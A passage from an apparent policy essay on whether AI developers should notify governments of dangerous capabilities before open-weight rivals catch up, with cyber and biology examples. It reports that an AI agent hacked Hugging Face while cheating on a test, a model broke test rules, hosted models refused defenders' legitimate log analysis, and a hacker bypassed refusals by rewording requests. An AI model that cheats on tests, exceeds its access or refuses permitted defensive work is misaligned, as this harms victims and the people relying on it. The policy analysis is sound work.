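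Some of the proposed responses would stop working the day an open-weight rival tool appeared. The developer could limit its own tool to people at recognised institutions, but anyone could download the open-weight one and use it without permission. Each design could carry a signed certificate showing DNA suppliers what the user had asked for. But to catch designs from an uncontrolled tool, suppliers would have to refuse every order without a certificate, including orders from scientists who hadn't used AI. Better screening and new vaccines would still help, whichever tool the attacker used.

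Most of the responses that the plan lists for other dangers divide in the same way:

| Response to a notice | Who acts | Still useful once anyone can download an equal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Find and patch software flaws | Developers, agencies, software makers | Yes, wherever operators have installed the patches |
| Improve DNA screening | DNA suppliers | Yes |
| Develop vaccines and antibodies | Health agencies | Yes, if they are ready |
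| Warn other governments | Government | Yes, if they have had time to prepare |
| Guard the weights against theft | Developer | No, for that level of ability |
| Restrict users or delay release | Developer | No |
| Refuse to host a dangerous model | Cloud companies | Partly, since some people have their own machines |

If the first tool had been open from the start, defenders warned after its release could have used only the responses that still help at that point, with no head start on any of them.

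### What the argument assumes

Early notice gives useful time to prepare only if the leading developer reports, open-weight models take long enough to catch up, defence is possible and somebody acts.

Pilz and colleagues give good reasons to expect the biggest spenders to lead, but note that biology may be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A university or small company could therefore be the first to build a dangerous biological tool, and might not be part of any reporting arrangement. A large developer can also miss an ability in its own model. Toner warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no warning window. Something like this may have happened on a small scale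 with Mythos, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models.

How long the lag needs to be depends on the job. Six months may be plenty for fixing a popular web browser but far too short for replacing old control systems in thousands of water plants. Even if the lag is too short to finish the work, defenders who have done half of it are better off than if they had never started. Toner doubts that even a well-used buffer would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new dangers arrived within a few years.

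Whether defence is possible varies by field. A stronger model gives defenders a real advantage in finding software flaws. Pilz and colleagues point out that in biology, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Defenders would then have to rely on keeping the materials from potential attackers.

Finally, a notice helps only if the recipient acts on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* reported in 2024 that no federal agency was clearly responsible for some newer dangers, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. Lawfare warned in 2026 that unless the administration built up its technical staff and its ability to evaluate open models, a future jump in capabilities could leave it with no options except a crackdown or acceptance.

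Officials may also have mixed motives. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* explains that governments sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them for espionage or attack. This is a concern for the June order because the NSA, a spy agency, decides which models qualify.

### Notice without the power to stop a release

Warning a government may help even if the government can't stop the release. Kraprayoon and colleagues say their plan puts no restrictions on how companies operate. They want to inform a wide range of agencies and companies that can respond, so that the developer doesn't have to deal with the danger alone.

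The argument that early notice buys time to prepare works well for cyberattacks. The responses that remain useful after an open-weight release depend mostly on software makers, infrastructure operators and health agencies, and a government can prompt them to act without controlling AI developers. Blocking one company's release wouldn't fix vulnerabilities in the power grid or stop another company's release. CyberScoop similarly says that the export controls the US government imposed on Mythos, and later revoked, could only have been a temporary solution because other companies would soon catch up.

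Notice can also help a government obtain powers it lacks. In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu said that fear of advanced models wasn't enough for him to legislate on, adding, "I would need to know what is the threat". A confirmed report of a specific ability is the sort of evidence he was asking for.

Early notice helps much less with dangers that nobody can defend against in time. If a tool could design a new pathogen and no screening or vaccine would be ready, a warning alone would do little to prevent an attack. Pilz and colleagues accept this and want governments to prepare ways of restricting such abilities before they appear. Someone can therefore believe that notice gives valuable time to fix software and still want governments to have the power to block the most dangerous biological tools. That power would have to cover every developer able to build one, including those that never report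 anything.

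## The case that notice is futile once others publish equal models

Skeptics of notice tend to agree with its supporters that dangerous abilities will spread, but they question whether anyone can make good use of the time before that happens. They argue that people may be able to download an equal model before officials have done much, and that the companies that give notice are mostly not the ones that publish weights. They also worry that a company that reports a dangerous ability may bring restrictions on itself that its rivals escape, and that companies may then report less.

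### Timing

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance) jointly said they expected the most advanced AI models to transform both cyberattack and defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It asked business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access controls and prepare for break-ins.

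Four days later Uren interpreted this as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI hacking tools from malicious people. The agencies didn't say this or mention open-weight models in their statement, and their advice would make sense even if only a few attackers had strong AI.

Uren does have evidence. An independent evaluation found that Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January, was competitive on structured cyber tasks with two leading American models that were only about two months old. But it was worse than they were at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that made Mythos alarming.

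Uren also describes a man who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research obtained the man's working files. He had carelessly edited his CV on the hijacked server he used for the attacks. He often typed vague requests and left the model to find weak points, write the attack code and collect the data. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. Uren concludes that governments should plan for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and should worry less about safeguards and export bans.

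Uren never discusses capability notices, but his argument easily extends to them. Suppose a government takes two months to check a company's finding, two more to agree on a plan and four to get utilities to carry it out. If somebody publishes an equal model after six months, the utilities will be halfway through carrying out the plan.

This defeats the aim of stopping the spread but only partly defeats the aim of gaining time, because the utilities have done half their work. Uren himself recommends tightening cybersecurity across government and business, which is the kind of work a notice is meant to prompt.

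Officials may already know enough, which would be a more serious problem for supporters of notice. The Five Eyes agencies admit that the actions they recommend "are not new". A hospital should replace its unsupported software whether or not an AI company has just found that its model can attack hospitals. By June 2026 it was widely known that AI was getting good at hacking, so another notice saying so would add little unless it listed the systems defenders should fix first. A notice could make more difference in biology, where preparing might mean starting work on a vaccine that nobody would otherwise develop.

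### Whether a short window is worth having

One reply to the timing argument is that unfinished defences are better than none. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the recent catch-up lag at four to seven months. Work done in the first weeks of such a window may well protect more people than work done in the rest of it, because the makers of popular software can update most of their users automatically.

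Sceptics can answer that attackers will go after whoever is left. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, has pointed out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He was disputing a claim that open models help defenders, but his point also applies here. The Five Eyes agencies similarly warn that slow patching is a particular risk for operational systems with long update cycles.

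Patching can even help attackers a little, because a published patch shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests how well models can take advantage of this. It gives a model a vulnerable version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes it, and asks for the most powerful attack the model can build on the unpatched version. The test covers 41 flaws and gives credit for each stage a model reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

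The open-weight model GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), compared with 57% for an early version of Mythos. GLM-5.2 is therefore far from reliable at this, but attackers can keep trying until everyone has installed the patch.

A short window is still worth having, but its value depends on how defenders use it. They would probably achieve more by spending a month getting existing patches installed at water plants than by spending it finding new flaws that those plants would not patch.

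### Copies without the original's safeguards

The useful part of the window may also end before an open-weight model has fully caught up. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, so it is harder to say how far ahead Opus 4.7 was at hacking.

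CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI wrote asking for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack over many steps. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse requests that sound criminal, and an attacker can easily word a request so that it doesn't.

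GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place throughout, so it regards these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

The next version, GLM-5.3, was no stricter about hacking. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, reported that fairly simple techniques got past the model's safeguards.

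The original model's safeguards can also be weak. The hacker in Uren's example ran more than 1,000 sessions, in which GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that a client had authorised the work. Opus 4.7 appears to be much stricter, but another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for recent closed models from Google and xAI. Google and xAI can fix their models after such a report, but Z.AI can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

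So if a company's notice says that its safeguards work well, officials should ignore that part when they plan for the open-weight equivalent.

### Coverage

Even a prompt and honest notice describes only the reporting company's model. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the White House's voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese open-weight models.

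The August decision exempted open-weight models, and for now they have no separate check. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, defends the exemption. It argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and different relationships with the government, so identical checks would produce paperwork without equal protection. That may be right, but it is a reason to design a separate check for open-weight models.

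Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A Chinese company could therefore follow those rules closely without testing for the abilities that worry American officials most.

The coverage argument refutes the idea that notice can stop the spread. But a notice can still serve as a forecast of other companies' models, so it can serve the other two aims as long as the companies that report stay ahead. They were clearly ahead in mid-2026, when CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

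By the autumn the evidence was more mixed. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The gap looked much wider on longer attacks, where GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. A government that relied on notices alone might get reasonable warning of the longer attacks but very little of the simpler ones.

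These comparisons cover only the models that companies have released or described. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks it "quite possible" that China has very good models that it keeps private, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Notice from an American company would not reveal whether such models exist, although it might suggest what they could do. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the chips and data to compete at the top, which would make such models less likely.

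Publishers can also give warning themselves. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. The announcement was in effect a public capability notice from a company that no American arrangement covers. But two weeks gives a utility very little time to act, and attackers could read the announcement too.

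### Incentives

A US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Four days later, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2. That model was weaker, but the sequence is uncomfortable for anybody who wants companies to be open with officials. Stamos said that China's military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at Americans for cutting each other off.

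Companies may learn to keep quiet. A company that fears the answer can decide not to ask the government whether its model falls under the June order. It could also report later in development, which would be hard to spot because the number of notices would stay the same even though the government had less warning.

The directive is weak evidence that reporting itself gets companies into trouble. Officials gave Anthropic no details of their concern, but the company understood that they had learned of a bypass method, which is different from reacting to a capability notice. OpenAI evidently didn't think silence was safer, since it went public with its concerns about Astra in August, after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two months earlier.

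If companies did stop reporting, all three aims of notice would fail. But whether they stop depends on how governments use the notices. A company loses little if officials use its report only to organise patching, but a lot if they use it to block a release. When an equal open-weight model is a few months away, blocking a release has little lasting effect. Officials could therefore promise not to use notices to block releases, at least over hacking capabilities, and give up less than it might seem. That promise would be harder to make about a model that could design a pandemic virus.

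Restrictions can also make it harder for people outside government to prepare. A security researcher told Axios that he uses the most advanced models to study how abilities such as persuasion and finding flaws are developing. He fears that if the government restricts access to those models, defenders will have fewer ways to anticipate new abilities.

### Barnett's case for preventing training

Uren would let dangerous models spread and harden the targets. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the same difficulty is a reason to stop some models from existing at all. Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. He is concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include any that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that would,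 or be modified to do either. A model whose only dangerous skill is a talent for AI research might therefore count.

Barnett focuses on training mainly because it is much easier to monitor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes only a few. Once the weights are public, a government that wanted to stop people using them would have to monitor even very small groups of chips everywhere.

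He therefore sketches an international agreement to ban training runs above a set amount of computing. Countries would gather their AI chips in monitored data centres, track the production of new ones, restrict research that undermines the limit and let rivals verify all this. People could go on using existing models that aren't catastrophically dangerous. He then lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of such a regime:

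| What goes wrong | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Developers find ways round chip monitoring |
| The training limit | Better algorithms; new methods, including running models for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | |
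| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power shifts | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; enforcement is weak |

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, then in two years it would take about 1,100 at the slowest rate and three at the fastest. Nobody could police a limit of three chips, so Barnett's plan to limit computing might work for many years or hardly any.

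Barnett is surely right that a government can't reverse the release of a dangerous model, but how much harm the model does still depends on how well defenders have prepared. His conclusion that governments must prevent training is therefore much stronger for models that can't be defended against. His plan also requires the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres. He doubts that world leaders would accept this today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

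Barnett thinks it may be too late once a dangerous model exists, but he still wants governments to require developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. He would also protect whistleblowers, and suggests that governments could station permanent inspectors inside companies, as they do at nuclear plants. He argues that officials can't restrain development in time if they don't know how close it is to producing a dangerous model. Without such reports, a company could train and publish a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone in government had heard of it.

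For Barnett's purpose, the report has to come earlier than most capability notices would. If a company tells the government that a finished model is catastrophically dangerous, the weights already exist, and Barnett thinks nobody can prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Developers save many copies during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The most useful time to report would be when models are getting close to that level of danger, for instance when they have begun to automate much of a company's research.

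Before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, and Barnett concedes that test scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. He therefore wants governments to act early, which might stop some models that would have been harmless.

Mandatory reporting at home would also miss foreign developers. Barnett suggests that governments track progress abroad, and that the United States and China tell each other what their unreleased models can do. That would help with Stamos's worry about private Chinese models, provided each side believed the other.

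## The case for leaving open-weight releases free

Barnett would stop some models from existing, but other people doubt that open-weight models are the main problem. They think these models help defenders as well as attackers, and that restrictions should wait for evidence of serious harm. Most of them could accept capability notices that only inform officials, since their objection is to a government using such information to block a release.

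### The Kimi K3 dispute

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones at some tasks and cost less to use. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within days, officials in Washington were discussing how to keep Chinese models out of American companies.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared.

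This time Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. Senior officials also debated banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*.

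K3 was less dangerous than the alarm suggested. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint test in which models attacked a simulated corporate network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed to run arbitrary code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20. However, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same, though nobody was defending the simulated network.

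The next day 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI and Google signed within days (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

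The letter's signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". Blocking a release because of a capability notice, before anyone has done any harm, would go against that request, but governments could still use the notice to get utilities to patch their software.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares in businesses built mainly on closed ones. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". The administration backed off for the time being, and in August it left open-weight models out of its framework.

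### Models that defenders can run themselves

The best evidence for the letter's security claims comes from a break-in that same month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent got into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To work out what the agent had done, staff wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands. The hosted models they tried first blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

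The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log never left the company. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. The incident is a strong example for the signatories because an open model helped defend against an attack by closed ones.

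Hugging Face's experience supports a narrower conclusion than the letter's. The letter claims that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', but Hugging Face managed with a weaker one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier. Closed developers could also give vetted defenders versions with fewer filters. This would help those who apply in advance, but a hospital might not think to apply until someone is already inside its network. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

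Open-weight models may also help with software that no large security programme will ever reach. Moonshot makes this argument in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, citing older systems that get little attention. The company nevertheless removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without that precaution. A developer can evidently hold back some dangerous ability and still publish a useful model.

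Outside researchers can test a published model without its developer's permission. The Straits Times reported that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after being told not to, so it reached correct answers by breaking the test's rules. K3's weights weren't yet out when AISI and CAISI tested it, and they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Outside testing is useful to governments that get no notices from Chinese developers, though the most thorough checks can't be done until the weights are released.

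### Control by a few companies

Some supporters of open weights worry less about hackers than about whoever controls the closed models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter to readers on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 and the US government's intervention both showed how easily others can cut off access to AI. Businesses and countries, according to the letter, are now hurrying to get models that nobody can switch off. Published weights meet that need because nobody can recall them.

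Nathan Lambert applied the argument to security in April 2026, when only Anthropic's chosen partners had access to Mythos. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he wrote that the world can't depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. He also thought cost would keep most attackers from using an open model of that size. He roughly estimated that running one would take about 100 high-end chips and cost $10,000 a day.

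That would rule out most teenagers but not a government or a successful ransomware gang. Lambert conceded that hacking might be a red line for open releases. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos in Anthropic's test of working attacks, so the question of a red line had become urgent much sooner than the 6-to-18-month gap he gave would suggest.

On 22 July a group of 179 startups objected to bans, telling the administration that denying them models available abroad would be "a tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. Testing and legal duties raise a different problem. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that some proposals would make developers responsible for what other people do with their models, which a developer that has published its weights can't monitor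 or prevent.

This objection is strong against liability for later misuse but weaker against capability notices, because the developer would report only its own test results, before publication. Few small companies can afford to train a model near a dangerous threshold. The hard case is a small company that downloads a large model and trains it further for security work. The modified model might cross a threshold without anyone at the company knowing how to test for that.

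### How much danger a release adds

Whether a release is worth restricting depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating this and try it on the automated search for software flaws:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack and how. Here, anyone from a lone hacker to a state uses a model to find flaws.
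2. Work out how much risk there would be without open-weight models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws.
3. List the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, compared with older tools or closed models. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully used them in this way.
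5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk. They could use the models to find and fix flaws themselves.
6. State the assumptions. The main ones were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Their procedure isn't designed to favour openness, since it gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. People had already used open models to make vast numbers of these images, and good defences were hard to find. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis.

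For hacking, several of the inputs have changed since 2024. The free tools available then could find flaws, but they couldn't work through a corporate network without human direction, which K3 managed in one of ten attempts. There is also evidence of real misuse. State-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026).

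We can't tell from that increase how much the open weights added. The groups might have launched more attacks anyway, or got similar help from a closed model by disguising their requests, as the hacker in Uren's example did. Kapoor and colleagues also treat malicious software as a separate threat that needs its own analysis. The assumption about access has held up fairly well, because the best closed models are still ahead and some defenders got Mythos early. But Hugging Face's experience shows that filters can block defenders when they most need help. Officials can no longer assume that the marginal risk is low, though nobody seems to have measured the current risk.

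Comparing a new model with those already available for download can also hide a lot of risk. Each release may add little, even when ten in a row add a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, raised this problem in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (2025). OpenAI's tests showed fairly convincingly that the model was little better at biology than other open-weight models, but Greenblatt thought the total risk from models at that level mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom among companies.

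Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

### Greenblatt's trade-off

Greenblatt attempted that weighing in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Anthropic had just announced that it couldn't rule out its Opus 4 model significantly helping people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Greenblatt asked whether it would be bad to publish the weights of a model with that ability.

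He estimates that such releases would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which all such models are closed and well safeguarded. Most of this comes from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID killed about 30 million people by his count, and he thinks the releases would raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A 0.1% increase would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so a total of 100,000 requires an increase nearer 0.3%, or some pandemics worse than COVID. He calls the estimate very uncertain.

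At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large, so he would think the releases harmful if these were the only considerations.

A much larger danger changes Greenblatt's mind. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects this and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain a model, remove its refusals and study its internal workings, which may help prevent a takeover. They also let the public see what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the expected deaths from open releases.

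Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so openness would need to cut the danger of a takeover by only about one part in 16,000 to save 100,000 lives. An increase of the same size would kill as many people. The argument therefore depends much less on the pandemic estimate than on whether open weights reduce the danger of a takeover at all. Greenblatt thinks they do on balance, but he admits they could also help outsiders build more powerful AI.

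A commenter on his essay disputed the research benefit, having found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models. The researchers mostly used much smaller models, which become dangerous later than the largest ones. If that is right, developers could publish small models and keep the largest ones closed without hindering much safety research.

Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for these releases, because that would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he thinks people who worry mainly about an AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either. He estimated that releasing gpt-oss-120b would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation and still tentatively supported the release, noting that Redwood would probably find the model useful in its own research.

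He would change his view if closed developers gave safety researchers better access, or if models became capable enough that he expected open releases to be harmful. He expects that once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. His support in 2025 therefore doesn't necessarily extend to the open-weight models of late 2026.

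Greenblatt wants developers to filter virology out of training data, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He also thinks better screening of DNA orders, which a capability notice could prompt, could remove most of the risk at this early level of ability.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights for a different reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he predicts that they probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he would wait until this is obvious before trying to restrict them.

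Alexander expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers that long to warn everyone and prepare before an open-weight model becomes dangerous. The lead may be shorter for hacking, since US government testers put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American models. He doesn't discuss capability notices, but his plan relies heavily on them, because the lead won't help others prepare much if the companies keep what they know to themselves.

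He also argues that people hate making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but will accept almost anything after one. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early restrictions only where waiting for the "first foreshock", a small early disaster, would be too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

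Alexander thinks criminal hackers would do billions of dollars of damage and the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about biological attacks, but points out that most such attackers are incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make these attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to panic as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people.

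He also wants to give openness a chance, because he thinks people who own their AI will be freer than those who rent it from a company.

### Whether anyone would notice the first harm

Waiting works only if small disasters come before large ones and people recognise the small ones. For hacking, the first condition seems likely to hold. Attacks happen every day, so a rise in their number or severity should be visible well before a catastrophe.

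Biological attacks are so rare that AI might pass through the mildly dangerous stage before anyone tries one. Alexander calls this the strongest counterargument. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI doubled the effectiveness of attacks every four months. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take about nine doublings, or three years. With one serious attempt every five years on average, there would be a 55% chance of no attempt in that time. With one attempt a year, the chance would fall to 5%.

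Alexander answers that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. That may be true, but the record of past attacks can't confirm it. The median he cites is also a poor guide to this danger, because nearly all the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from rare pandemics. A pathogen that spreads between people could go from no deaths to millions without an intermediate stage like the anthrax mailing.

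People might also fail to recognise that an open-weight model had caused an early disaster. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it didn't know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI could identify the model because it had spotted the activity on its own systems. If the attacker had been running a downloaded model, there might have been no company with records to check, and the public might never have learned that an open-weight model was responsible.

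Biology again looks worse. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do this partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody would see the same requests if they were made to a model on a private computer. Reports of misuse of closed models could therefore give early warning about the open-weight models that follow, although careful attackers will avoid any model whose developer monitors its use.

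Governments and companies sometimes act without waiting for a disaster. Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and in the same month China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malicious software. If others do likewise, Alexander is too pessimistic about politics, and early action is easier than he thinks.

If they don't, a ban after the first disaster will come too late to restrict the model that helped cause it, and defenders will have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand.

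## The case for binding every developer, open-weight ones included

Governments that wait for a first disaster depend on developers to warn them voluntarily. Some people want the law to require a warning from every developer of a sufficiently capable model, including the Chinese companies that voluntary arrangements miss. They think warnings work only if they are compulsory and come before anyone publishes the weights.

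A legal duty would also bind a company's rivals, so reporting a worrying result would put it at less of a disadvantage.

Companies might also get fairer treatment. The Institute for Law & AI describes a case in which a model apparently surprised the US government, and officials responded by using powers not designed for AI, without giving the company due process. The institute wants Congress to pass a law to fix this.

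### What Amodei and Warner propose

On 27 July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants tests to settle whether open-weight models are more dangerous, and he thinks developers may find ways to make them safer. One method keeps dangerous skills in separate parts of the model, which the developer can leave out of the release. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated this method only at small scale.

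Amodei's strongest reason for testing models before release is the biological risk. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed COVID vaccines. If he is right, officials who first heard of such a model when its weights were published could do very little.

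Anthropic's statement doesn't specify who would run the tests, how long before release they would happen or what would follow if a model failed. The last point matters most because it determines whether the rule is a licence, where a failed test blocks the release, or a form of compulsory notice, where a developer has to share its results but may release the model anyway.

Senator Mark Warner had called for mandatory testing six days earlier, and his bill answers most of these questions. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would work like this:

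1. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, decides which abilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
2. A developer whose model has such an ability, or "could be modified to exhibit" it, enters the model in a public register.
3. At least 21 days before release, the developer gives the NSA the weights and all the software needed to run the model.
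4. The NSA tests the model and offers advice, which the developer is free to ignore.

*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The developer may release the model after 21 days even if the NSA hasn't finished testing it.

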